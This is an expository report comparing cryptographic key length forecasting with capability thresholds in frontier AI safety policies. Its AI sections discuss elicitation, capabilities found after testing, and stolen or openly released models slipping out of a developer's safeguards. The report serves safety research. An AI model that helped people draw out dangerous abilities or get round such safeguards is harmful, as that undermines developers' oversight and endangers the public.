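# What AI safety thresholds can learn from cryptographic key length recommendations

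## Two kinds of limit set against future progress

A key length recommendation states how long a cryptographic key must be to keep data secret until a given year. Standards bodies and academic cryptographers publish these recommendations, which depend on forecasts of the computers and methods attackers will have by then. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI models have been setting limits that involve a similar difficulty. A developer defines a level of dangerous ability, tests new models against it, and commits to adding safeguards or halting if a model reaches it. But people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after testing ends. Whoever sets either kind of limit has only present knowledge to work from, but the limit has to hold in later years.

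### What a key is, and why length helps

Encryption turns a readable message into ciphertext, a scrambled version that only someone with the right key can read. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against a burglar who knows the combination. NIST publishes its encryption algorithms for anyone to study, so an attacker may know how a message was encrypted but still lack the key.

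A key is a string of bits, ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dates from 1977, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2 to the power 56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one after another, and will on average find the right one about halfway through. Lenstra and Verheul illustrate the effect of key length in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. If a billion people each make a different guess at a 50-bit key, the chance that any of them finds it is about one in a million. Adding ten bits to the key reduces the chance to one in a billion.

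DES has about 72 quadrillion possible keys, which is too few to keep out modern computers. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses keys of at least 128 bits. A 128-bit key has nearly five sextillion times as many possible values as a DES key (a sextillion is a one with 21 zeros).

Longer keys are harder to break, but experts recommend particular lengths rather than telling everybody to use enormous keys, mostly because of the resources those would take. Barker and Barker point out that oversized keys can take longer to generate, use more memory and bandwidth, and slow down processing, and that some communications protocols have no room for them. Somebody therefore has to decide what length is enough, which depends on the attacker.

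### Symmetric keys and public keys

DES and AES are symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts the message, so the sender and receiver both need a copy beforehand. Public-key methods avoid this by using a pair of keys. The receiver publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to her, but only the private key can decrypt it. In everyday use, people typically combine the two methods, using a public-key method to set up a new symmetric key between strangers and that symmetric key to encrypt everything afterward. An attacker can target either method, so the whole arrangement is only as secure as the weaker one.

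The best-known public-key method is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two prime numbers that the owner keeps secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that multiplying two primes is easy, but working out which two were multiplied is very difficult. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 on paper, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes noticeably longer, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. A 2048-bit RSA key contains a number of more than 600 digits.

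Finding the two primes, which is called factoring, breaks the key. RSA keys are much longer than symmetric ones because there are much faster ways to factor than trying every possible prime. Lenstra and Verheul calculate that if trying every prime were the best attack, a 112-bit RSA number would be about as safe as a DES key. Barker and Barker, who measure security strength by the work the best known attack requires, pair 128-bit AES with 3072-bit RSA.

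The two families also weaken differently over time. Unless someone finds a flaw in AES itself, its attackers have to wait for faster or cheaper computers. RSA's attackers benefit from those too, but they also benefit from better factoring methods, which people have found repeatedly. Lenstra and Verheul call the state of the art in factoring "just a snapshot of work in progress".

### How long the secret has to last

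Suppose that in 2026 a clinic sends a hospital a patient's encrypted psychiatric record, and that disclosure would hurt the patient at any time in the next thirty years. An eavesdropper copies the ciphertext. He cannot read it, so he stores it. If in 2050 he has a computer or a method that breaks the key, he can read the record then, even if the clinic has since moved to better encryption, because his copy is still under the old key. The clinic therefore needed a key in 2026 that could resist the attackers of 2056.

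Security specialists call this threat "harvest now, decrypt later". In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, agency cryptographer Andrew Regenscheid applies it to quantum computers, which could in principle break today's public-key methods but are still much too small and unstable to do so. He notes that some data may have to stay secret for years or decades, such as health records, financial data, intellectual property and national security information. He argues that such data is exposed from the moment it is sent, so an organisation that waits for a capable quantum computer before acting will act too late.

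The number of years for which a secret must hold is its protection period. Barker and Barker, who call this the "security life" of the data, use it to work out when to stop encrypting that data with a given algorithm. For example, if an algorithm is projected to remain secure until the end of 2050, data that must stay secret for ten years should not be encrypted with it after the end of 2040. They warn that decisions meant to be temporary have often proved inadequate because the data stayed sensitive much longer than anyone expected. The algorithm's lifetime can also end before 2050 if cryptographers find a new weakness or attackers' computing power grows faster than forecast.

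None of these dates is certain, so a responsible user, as Lenstra and Verheul write, keeps a comfortable distance between the last date on which she is willing to use a system and the date when she believes it will be vulnerable. A margin is a distance of this kind, left deliberately between a limit and the point at which one expects harm.

### Limits on what an AI model can do

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies were voluntary at first. They have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European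 Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

Nine of the twelve policies in METR's count contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers could instead limit the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger, since a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have none. Or they could limit the risk directly, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation regulators have a long record of failures to estimate from, and AI developers have nothing comparable. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability as a workable compromise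 between computing power and risk, and as the most common choice.

The plainest example is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses this threshold if it could get a determined graduate past the points where such a person would otherwise fail, which takes far more than explaining how vaccines work. For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users get exemptions, and security measures for the model itself.

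The dangerous ability and the useful one are largely the same. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that a model able to reason over biological data or guide laboratory experiments could speed up research, but could also help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats. These people would still need a laboratory and the materials, which OpenAI counts as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Leaving biology out to stay clear of the threshold would therefore mean giving up much of what makes the model useful.

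### Testing a model, and how hard the testers try

Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to find out which side of a threshold it is on. For the biological threshold, testers may compare a model's answers to specialist questions with those of experts. They may also give novices a task, some with the model and some without, and see whether those with it get further. People still have to interpret the results. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its policy, it based that conclusion on expert assessments as well as test results.

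A test score also depends on how testers run the test. A model that gets a hard calculation wrong when it has to answer at once may get it right if it can work through the steps or run code. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that there are many ways to raise a model's performance after training, and that rigorous elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating what the model can do. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's count include an intention to test models with this kind of elicitation.

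AI evaluators estimate a model's capability from the best elicitation they can manage, roughly as cryptographers estimate a key's strength from the best attack they know of. If better elicitation exists, the model is more capable than the evaluators think, just as a key is weaker than cryptographers think if a better attack exists. Either estimate can be wrong without any change to the model or the key.

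### The shared problem

An evaluation that puts a model below a threshold thus shows only that the model is below it under the elicitation that the testers knew about and had time for. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper on elicitation methods, reports numerous cases in which people have brought out latent capabilities in a model, sometimes long after its release.

METR (2024) explains why more testing beforehand may not be enough. Even if a developer can guarantee that nobody will steal the model, it is hard to bound what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, and many users will try many different approaches if the model is widely available. If someone steals the model or the developer releases it openly, outsiders can also train it further. METR says the threat a developer tests against should include each of these possibilities that is realistic for its model.

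A stolen or openly released model looks much like the ciphertext an eavesdropper has stored. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model when someone discovers a new way to draw out a dangerous ability. It can do neither for copies that other people hold, so its original safety judgement has to stay true for as long as anyone keeps a copy and the ability remains dangerous. Barker and Barker make a similar distinction for data. Ciphertext that never left its owner's control may still be safe after the encryption weakens, and the owner can protect it again with something stronger, but any ciphertext that outsiders could have copied is suspect once the encryption weakens. A safety judgement therefore seems to have a protection period too, and its length depends partly on who has the model.

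Cryptographers have set limits of this sort for decades. The question is which parts of their recommendations (the unit of strength, the forecast, the margin, the expiry date) could help AI developers allow for capabilities that people draw out of a model only after the developer has tested it. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison, so many of the links between the two fields, including the similarity between copied models and stored ciphertext, are inferences from reading their documents together.

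This report begins with the unit of measurement, because a margin has to be measured in something and "significantly help" is not obviously a quantity. It then covers the forecast of the future attacker, the margin that went with it, and the tables with expiry dates that standards bodies made from such estimates. It compares the forecasts with the keys that people have since broken, although some breaks had little to do with key length. The rest of the report covers how much capability people have found in AI models after testing and what margins the policies now contain. The size of the margin a threshold would need depends on both, and so does how long a developer's decision should stand before someone reviews it.

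## How the cost of an attack is put on one scale

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits. A key has n bits of security strength if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n basic operations, so each added bit of strength doubles the attacker's work. The safety margin is the key's strength minus the attacker's capability, both in bits. If the most powerful attacker could manage 2^70 operations, a key with 112 bits of strength would have a margin of 42 bits, meaning that breaking it would take about four trillion times as many operations as the attacker could manage.

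### Counting the work to find a symmetric key

A good symmetric cipher has about as many bits of strength as there are bits in its key. When Lenstra and Verheul wrote, nobody had published a way to break DES substantially faster than trying the keys one by one, despite many years of research. So a 56-bit DES key has about 56 bits of strength. (The average search ends halfway through, but that saves only one bit.) Triple DES, which applies DES three times with three different keys, is an exception. Its keys total 168 bits, but Barker and Barker rate its strength at only 112 bits because there is a faster attack than trying every combination.

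The basic operation here is one trial of a key, which took 360 to 500 clock cycles on the Pentium processors of the time. Factoring involves no keys to try, so comparing it with key search takes a more general unit. The traditional one is the Mips Year, the amount of computing that a single DEC VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, does in a year. Orman and Hoffman (2004), in *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys*, put it at about 30 trillion instructions. (Their document, also known as RFC 3766, is official advice for people who build Internet systems.)

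Critics complained that nobody could apply the Mips Year consistently to processors with different instruction sets. Lenstra and Verheul agreed, but kept the unit because it was popular, and tied it to a machine they could test. They counted a year on a 450 MHz Pentium II PC as 450 Mips Years. By that measure, a DES key search takes about half a million Mips Years, or four months on 3,500 such PCs.

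### The number field sieve

When Lenstra and Verheul wrote, the number field sieve was the fastest published way to factor an RSA number. John Pollard invented it in 1988 for numbers of a special form, and others extended it to all numbers. The first of its two main stages, sieving, collects a vast quantity of numerical relations, and thousands of separate computers can share that work with hardly any communication. The second, the matrix stage, combines the relations and is much harder to divide among computers.

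The sieve's running time is roughly proportional to this expression:

L[n] = exp(1.9229 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

Here n is the number to factor, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The natural logarithm, ln n, is proportional to the number's length, and is about 355 for 512 bits and 710 for 1024 bits. The power is the constant 1.9229, which comes from the mathematical analysis of the sieve, multiplied by the cube root of ln n and by ln(ln n) raised to the power two-thirds. When the key doubles from 512 to 1024 bits, the cube root rises only from 7.1 to 8.9, and the last term from 3.3 to 3.5. If the power were ln n itself, each extra bit would double the work, as with a symmetric key, but here it adds much less.

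The exponent works out to 44.3 for a 512-bit number and 60.1 for a 1024-bit number. Factoring the longer number therefore takes e to the power 15.8, or about 7.5 million, times as much work, which is about 23 doublings. Lengthening an RSA key from 512 to 1024 bits thus adds only about 23 bits of strength, whereas 512 extra bits in a symmetric key would add 512.

### From one measurement to a larger number

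The formula gives only relative work, so somebody has to factor a large number and record the effort. Lenstra and Verheul used the factorization of a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999. It took the equivalent of at most 20 years on one PC, which is less than 10,000 Mips Years. The estimated effort for another number is this measured effort multiplied by the ratio of that number's value of L to the 512-bit number's value.

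Breaking a 1024-bit key would take 10,000 Mips Years times 7.5 million, or 75 billion Mips Years. A DES search takes half a million, so the 1024-bit key is about 150,000 times as hard to break as a DES key. That is a little over 17 doublings, and adding them to DES's 56 bits gives about 73 bits of strength. Lenstra and Verheul's shortcut for this calculation also gives just over 73, which they round up to 74.

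Without a measurement, the formula overestimates the number of operations. For the 1999 number it predicts about 20 quintillion, but the real figure was below 300 quadrillion, nearly 70 times lower. Orman and Hoffman checked the formula against four factorizations and concluded that its result should be multiplied by about 0.02. With this correction, RSA is five or six bits weaker than the formula alone implies.

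The measurements are rough. The people who factored the smallest of the four numbers used about 1,700 Mips Years but thought 500 would have been enough with more memory, so Orman and Hoffman entered 500. In their list, a 528-bit number took 3,000 Mips Years, although the shorter 512-bit number had taken 8,000. They note that each large factorization usually brings some improvement in the method, so the formula tends to slightly overestimate the work needed for the next one.

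### How far the formula can stretch

Lenstra and Verheul warn that this kind of scaling works only if the two numbers do not differ too much in size. The full formula adds a correction to the 1.9229, written o(1), which shrinks toward zero as n grows without limit. The theory does not give its value for any actual key, so people leave it out. This matters little over a short range, but over a long range the correction shrinks enough that the scaled figure overestimates the time an attacker needs.

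That error is in the dangerous direction, because it makes long keys look stronger than they are. Lenstra and Verheul generally chose to underestimate the attacker's effort, and they concede that the error means their RSA keys should be slightly longer. They thought the effect minor and did not correct for it.

Lenstra had taken a harsher view a few years earlier, in a paper he wrote with three colleagues after factoring a 129-digit RSA number in 1994. They had used an older method whose running time has a similar formula, and they warned that ignoring the o(1) and treating the formula as a count of operations "hardly makes sense". Smart and Thomé (2021), who recall the paper in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*, add that even a ratio is a weak basis for extrapolation. People used ratios anyway, with some care, because everyone needed to know what key length to choose.

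Some of them extended the formula far beyond its recommended range. Orman and Hoffman recommend their factor of 0.02 for numbers of 100 to 200 decimal digits, but their table of key sizes runs up to 14,596 bits, which is about 4,400 digits. The longest keys in any such table are far larger than any number that had been factored. An error of several bits probably matters little at 250 bits of strength, where an attack would fail either way, but it matters more near 80 bits.

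### The equivalent key sizes

The table below compares the RSA key sizes, in bits, that four sources match to each strength. ECRYPT was a series of European research projects that published influential recommendations between 2004 and 2018. The figures for Lenstra and Verheul come from applying their conversion rule to their list of key sizes, which stops at 4047 bits.

| Strength in bits | NIST | ECRYPT (2018) | Orman and Hoffman | Lenstra and Verheul |
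|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1024 | 1024 | 1228 | about 1220 |
| 112 | 2048 | – | 2077 or 2439 | about 2420 |
| 128 | 3072 | 3072 | about 3100 | about 3220 |
| 192 | 7680 | – | 8719 (for 200 bits) | – |
| 256 | 15,360 | 15,360 | 14,596 (for 250 bits) | – |

RSA keys have to grow much faster than the strength they provide. In NIST's column, doubling the strength from 128 to 256 bits requires a key five times as long.

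The sources' estimates differ most for the smallest keys. NIST rates a 1024-bit key at up to 80 bits of security, while the other two calculations give 73 or 74, which would make the key about a hundred times easier to break. The gap narrows for larger keys. If Orman and Hoffman's key sizes kept rising at the same rate beyond 250 bits of security, they would reach about 15,300 bits at the 256-bit level, almost the same as NIST's.

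ECRYPT's agreement with NIST is weak evidence that NIST is right, because Smart and Thomé describe ECRYPT's table as a summary of recommendations from various sources. Rounding accounts for some of the differences, since NIST's sizes are all multiples of 512. But Orman and Hoffman's two answers for 112 bits suggest that assumptions about the attacker's hardware matter more. They get 2439 by assuming that the attacker uses ordinary processors both to search for symmetric keys and to factor. They get 2077, close to NIST's 2048, by assuming that he has a trillion dollars and can buy special machines for the key search, but only ordinary processors for factoring. The special machines make the symmetric key easier to break, so a shorter RSA key is enough to match it.

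### Counting operations or counting dollars

Lenstra and Verheul call two systems computationally equivalent if breaking them takes about the same number of Mips Years. They call them cost equivalent if the hardware to break them in a given time costs the same. The two measures can differ widely because the same amount of computing can cost much more for one attack than for another. Key search repeats one short calculation and needs little memory, so it suits purpose-built chips. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for $130,000 that could search for a DES key in 112 hours. Sieving needs a fairly large, fast memory for every processor, and Lenstra and Verheul thought special hardware was unlikely to make much difference to attacks on RSA.

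On that view, someone attacking RSA has to buy PCs. Assuming a stripped-down PC cost $100, Lenstra and Verheul estimated that a Mips Year spent on factoring cost about 2,600 times as much as one spent on DES key search. A factor of 2,600 is about 11 doublings, so the 1024-bit key that had 74 bits of strength by computation has 85 by cost. They noticed that key sizes NIST was then proposing for its signature standard, from 1024 to 15,360 bits, closely matched their cost figures.

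Lenstra and Verheul nevertheless based their recommendations on computation, mainly because it allowed a rigorous analysis that depended little on their own judgement. Cost estimates depend on choices that are hard to defend and soon go out of date. Advertised prices for complete PCs ranged from nothing to $450, and a tenfold change in the assumed price changes the result by more than three bits. One could even argue that PCs cost an attacker nothing, since volunteers on the Internet had donated the computing for several public attacks. Computational equivalence and cost equivalence would then be the same. Lenstra and Verheul advised readers to take their cost factor "with a large grain of salt".

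In 2003 Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer published a design for TWIRL, a machine for the sieving stage of factoring. Orman and Hoffman advised that if TWIRL were built and the matrix stage also improved, conservative users should subtract about 11 bits from the strengths in their table. A key of about 1900 bits would then drop from roughly 100 bits of strength to 89. This change would be as large as Lenstra and Verheul's whole cost adjustment, but in the opposite direction. According to Smart and Thomé, nobody ever built TWIRL. Estimates of the cost of factoring a 1024-bit number in a year with special hardware ranged from $1.1 million for TWIRL to $200 million for SHARK, a later design that its inventors considered easier to build.

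Counting operations leaves out the memory an attack needs. The 112-bit figure for Triple DES assumes an attacker with about a billion gigabytes of memory, which Orman and Hoffman do not count. Robert Silverman, who analysed key lengths for RSA's research laboratory, thought memory was decisive. He argued that the sieving needed to factor a 1024-bit number would take nearly a billion machines with 170 gigabytes each, and that nobody would factor one until about 2037. Orman and Hoffman replied that demand for memory is hard to predict, since a popular new application could sharply increase sales at any time. They kept to the operation count, while admitting that it might be too conservative. Lenstra and Verheul called it "wishful thinking" to base security on an obstacle just because it exists at present.

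Dollars are more informative than bits for weak keys, where an attack is affordable. Smart and Thomé cite an estimate that finding a DES key on Amazon's cloud service cost $14,700 in 2012 and $4,500 in 2018. The whole drop came from Amazon cutting its prices, and DES still had 56 bits of strength. For strong keys, Lenstra and two colleagues suggested measuring energy instead. They estimated that an attack on 80 bits of strength takes enough energy to boil the average daily rainfall of the Netherlands, and an attack on 128 bits takes enough to boil away all the water on the planet.

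### Only the attacks people know about

Lenstra and Verheul call their key sizes "lower bounds", meaning that a key of at least that length should reach the stated strength against the attacks they considered. None of the tables proves that every attack must take that much work. Barker and Barker call their figures "estimated maximum" strengths, since a better attack can only lower them. In the 1980s, a new type of attack broke a popular family of public-key systems based on the knapsack problem. For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also explicitly assume that an attacker must factor the number to break the key, which nobody had proved.

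The best published attack may not be the best one that exists. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a detailed design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours. Lenstra and Verheul relate that someone at the conference complimented him and offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price.

A strength in bits also assumes that the attacker has a particular kind of computer. Barker and Barker write that quantum computing and advances in conventional attacks have called into question the use of a single number for different types of algorithm. For newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, they use five categories, each defined by comparison with a reference attack. Breaking a method in the lowest category must be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key, on either a conventional or a quantum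 computer. A 15,360-bit RSA key has 256 bits of strength on the old scale but does not qualify for the lowest category.

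## How the future attacker was forecast and the margin chosen

The work needed to break a key stays the same until somebody finds a better attack, but attackers can afford more computing every year. Anyone who recommends a key length for use until 2026 has to guess who will want to break the key, how much they will spend, and how much computing that money will buy by then. Between 1996 and 2004, a few cryptographers published such guesses in enough detail for others to check their reasoning.

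### Attackers sorted by budget

In the mid-1990s the US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only with 40-bit keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie, Rivest, Wiener and three colleagues, 1996) calculated how little protection that gave. It started from the hardware on sale in late 1995 and worked out what each kind of attacker could do with it.

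A casual attacker would borrow time on idle computers. Someone with a few hundred dollars could buy a field programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip its owner can configure for a particular task. A $200 FPGA tested 30 million DES keys a second, about a thousand times as many as a PC. Attackers with much more money could commission chips designed only for key search. These took a lot of engineering, but each finished chip cost about $10 and tested 200 million keys a second. Where the table gives two times, the shorter one is for custom chips.

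| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | almost nothing | 1 week | infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 24 or 0.18 seconds | 19 days or 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.7 or 0.005 seconds | 13 hours or 6 minutes | 70 |
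| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

Blaze and colleagues thought an intelligence agency might well spend $300 million on a key-search machine, less than the cost of the Glomar Explorer, a ship meant for salvaging a single Russian submarine. The machine would find a DES key in 12 seconds. A 75-bit key is 19 bits longer, so the search would take about 524,000 times as long, or some 70 days. If the machine lasted three years, it would find five keys a year at $19 million each.

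The agency can therefore still break a 75-bit key. Blaze and colleagues recommended that length as the minimum for 1995 because the victims "would have to be fat targets indeed". A key of that length has no margin against the agency, and the price of each search protects most users. The same arithmetic on the other rows suggests that a key of the "needed" length would take roughly two to ten months to find. The exception is a corporate department with custom chips, which would find a 60-bit key in about two days.

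"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" aimed for data encrypted in 1996 to be safe in 2016, because DES had already been in use for almost 20 years and some secrets last as long as the equipment that protects them. The paper assumed that the computing power available for a given price would double every 18 months, a popular version of Moore's law. Twenty years contain a little over 13 such doublings, which it rounded up to 14 bits. Adding these to the 75 bits it considered necessary in 1996 gives 89, and it recommended at least 90.

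The same calculation, run backward, gives a 61-bit key in 1975 as the equivalent of a 75-bit key in 1995. The US government proposed DES in 1975 with 56 bits. Critics at the time estimated that a $20 million machine could find one DES key a day. With five more bits, the machine would have needed about a month per key.

The forecast accounts only for faster hardware. It assumes that attackers' budgets stay fixed and that nobody finds a quicker attack than trying every key. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers regard the second assumption as rash and that many would use keys two or more times as long. When Matt Blaze announced the results on a mailing list in *Report available* (1996), he repeated the warning and called them an approximate "upper bound" on the strength of each key size. Anyone who wanted a margin had to add it themselves, but encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little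 more computing than with a 40-bit key. Blaze and colleagues therefore saw no point in matching the strength of a key to the value of the data, and advised using the strongest encryption for everything.

### The year in which DES was good enough

Lenstra and Verheul wanted a method that also covered public keys, where a generous guess at the length needed slows computation. They expressed each assumption as a number with a default value that readers could replace. Giry and Bulens (2020), whose website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* calculates key lengths by several published methods, describe Lenstra and Verheul's method as the first to take a mathematical approach based on concrete parameters.

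Any such method needs a definition of "secure enough". One option was to require that a key be, say, a million times harder to break than the largest key anyone had broken. Lenstra and Verheul rejected this because the multiple is arbitrary and no single choice would suit every user. Some systems also had no record of broken keys to start from, and the published record probably did not show the best that attackers could do.

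"Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes" asks users until what year they were willing to trust DES, because many companies had used it and could relate to its level of security. The default answer is 1982. DES came out in 1977 and was due for review every five years, so the paper assumes it was good enough for commercial use at least until the first review. Breaking DES took about half a million Mips Years on ordinary computers. A 1980 estimate for special hardware was two days on a machine costing $50 million.

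The method treats a key as adequate until a given year if breaking it in that year will be as far out of an attacker's reach as breaking DES was in 1982. The user only has to supply the year until which the secret must be kept.

This definition also covers attackers who do part of the work and hope to get lucky. Someone who searches 1% of the DES keys has a 1% chance of finding the right one. A user who trusted DES had accepted that risk, and the method keeps her later risk about the same or smaller.

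### How fast attackers improve

| Assumption | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DES gave adequate commercial protection until | 1982 | its first scheduled review |
| Computing power and memory per dollar double every | 18 months | Moore's law |
| Attackers' budgets double every | 10 years | growth of the US economy |
| Better methods halve the work of factoring every | 18 months | progress over the previous 25 years |
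| Better attacks on symmetric ciphers | none | users would switch to another cipher |

Lenstra and Verheul applied Moore's law to the computing power a dollar buys, because computing could go on getting cheaper even if chips stopped getting denser. Some people expected the law to fail around 2012, and others thought it too slow for large machines. Lenstra and Verheul checked their version against designs for DES-breaking machines. A $1 million version of the 1980 design would have taken 100 days to find a key. By Moore's law, a machine at the same price should have taken about six hours thirteen years later, and Wiener's $1 million design of 1993 needed three and a half. The $130,000 machine of 1998 fits less well, because it should have taken under five hours and took 112. They report the cryptographer Paul Kocher's explanation that the project was so small that each doubling of its budget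 would have quadrupled the machine's speed.

Growth in attackers' budgets matters much less than cheaper computing, which multiplies an attacker's power by about 100 over ten years. "Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes" assumed that budgets would only double in that time, in line with US gross national product. Without adjusting for inflation, that grew from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $7,269 billion in 1995.

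The separate rate for factoring methods is the part of the model most like elicitation in AI, because people learn to do more against the same key with the same computers. Lenstra and Verheul listed fifteen developments since the early 1970s that had each made factoring or a related problem substantially easier. Together, these developments had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had, so Lenstra and Verheul gave methods and hardware the same rate.

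To test that rate, they replaced their starting point, the 512-bit number factored in 1999, with older factorizations, and reported that the recommended sizes did not change significantly. Their formula fits the older factorizations less closely than this suggests. Starting from the 429-bit number factored in 1994, it predicts that factoring a 512-bit number in 1999 would take about 15,000 Mips Years, reasonably close to the actual figure of just under 10,000. Starting from the 333-bit number factored in 1988, it predicts fewer than 500. Using the 1988 result as the starting point would add about 200 bits to the RSA key size for 2026.

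*A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths* (Silverman, 2000) disputed the forecast rates of progress in both hardware and factoring methods. Silverman argued that the speed of sieving depends on how fast a computer can fetch numbers from memory, and that memory had not kept up with processors. The connection between processor and memory ran at 13 MHz in a VAX of 1977 and at 133 MHz in the newest PCs of 2000. That is a tenfold increase, whereas doubling every 18 months would have given an increase of about 40,000 times. He also thought factoring methods had little room left to improve. The algorithm for the matrix stage was already close to the theoretical optimum, so further progress would have to shrink the matrix or avoid it.

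Lenstra and Verheul had measured the effect of memory and found that it was less of a problem. A newer form of sieving did more calculation for each number it fetched, and on Pentium processors its speed rose in proportion to the processor's. Silverman replied that the newer Pentiums also had faster memory connections and larger caches, so the measurement did not show what would happen if only the processor improved.

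### Two keys worked out

Let s be the year until which the user trusted DES, m the number of months in which computing per dollar doubles, and b the number of years in which budgets double. The amount of computing that should be out of reach in year y is

500,000 × 2^(12(y − s)/m) × 2^((y − s)/b) Mips Years

and the symmetric key that requires this much work has a length of

56 + (y − s) × (12/m + 1/b) bits.

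(The published formula also adjusts for ciphers that run faster or slower than DES, and lets users forecast computing power regardless of price. At the default settings neither option changes anything.)

With m = 18 and b = 10, the second bracket is 0.667 + 0.1, so the key has to grow by about 0.77 bits a year. Over the 18 years from 1982 to 2000, that adds 13.8 bits to the initial 56, giving 69.8, or 70 rounded up. Over the 44 years to 2026, it adds 33.7 bits, giving a key of 90 bits after rounding up.

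An RSA key also has to allow for better factoring methods. Lenstra and Verheul assume that these halve the work of factoring a given number every 18 months. There are 18 such periods between 1999 and 2026, so the work should fall by a factor of 262,000. About 7 quadrillion Mips Years of computing should be out of an attacker's reach in 2026, so the key must be long enough to need 262,000 times that amount by the methods of 1999. Lenstra and Verheul scale up from the 512-bit number with L[n], the formula for the sieve's running time, and arrive at 2236 bits for 2026, compared with 952 for 2000.

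If factoring methods had not improved after 1999, about 1,530 bits would be enough for 2026. Roughly 700 of the 2,236 bits recommended for that year allow for later improvements in those methods.

Lenstra and Verheul agreed that unrounded key sizes such as 2236 give a misleading sense of precision, and described the exercise as "back-of-the-envelope" engineering. They printed the raw numbers anyway, partly because rounding up RSA sizes more coarsely than the others would have looked like bias against RSA. They were also tired of the belief that RSA key lengths must be a multiple of 32 or 64 bits, and did not want to encourage it.

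The entry for 2002 in their table is 1028 bits, which means that until about 2002 a 1024-bit key should be as hard to break, for the attackers of the day, as DES was in 1982. The date is not a forecast of when the key becomes breakable, so 1024-bit keys would not necessarily be unsafe after 2002.

### Where the margin is

The formulas contain no term for a margin. Most of the margin comes from the choice of 1982 as the starting year. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that commercial attackers of that year could not break DES, or would not find it worth the money, and the method preserves whatever gap there was between what those attackers could do and what breaking DES required. If DES was 100 times too hard for them, a 90-bit key will be 100 times too hard for their successors in 2026, provided the forecasts are right. Nobody measured the gap, so users cannot tell how many bits of margin they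 have.

They added some safety by consistently underestimating the work an attack would take, which made the recommended keys longer. For elliptic curve keys, another kind of public key, they started from an estimate of the work needed to break a 109-bit key under conditions that made the attack unusually easy. For RSA, they ignored the memory that sieving needs and the difficulty of dividing the matrix stage among many computers. They cited "strong and consistent indications" that somebody had designed, and might already have built, networks of PCs that could handle far larger matrices than any generally available computer. Using L[n] over a long range causes a small error in the opposite direction, but they thought it might disappear when users rounded the sizes up.

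They also assumed that attackers could do more than the published record showed. "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" they asked, adding that unpublished work could safely be assumed to be many years ahead. Their method therefore excludes arguments such as "nobody broke a 512-bit key until 1999, so 1024-bit keys must be safe for quite a while."

Silverman plotted the lengths of the largest numbers factored since 1970 and found that they lay close to a straight line, rising by 4.23 decimal digits a year. He extended the line to 309 digits, the length of a 1024-bit number, and predicted that a number of that size would be factored in 2037. The mathematician Richard Brent assumed on theoretical grounds that the cube root of the length would grow steadily, and this different curve gave 2018, 19 years earlier.

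Silverman found the straight line puzzling, since faster computers and the shape of L[n] should have made the record accelerate. He suggested that people had been putting less effort into each new record. Thousands of machines across the Internet had worked on a 129-digit number, while a smaller group used about 300 faster PCs to do the sieving for the 512-bit number. If so, the line reflects public effort, and a determined attacker could factor much larger numbers than it suggests. He conceded that no one could say what private efforts might have achieved.

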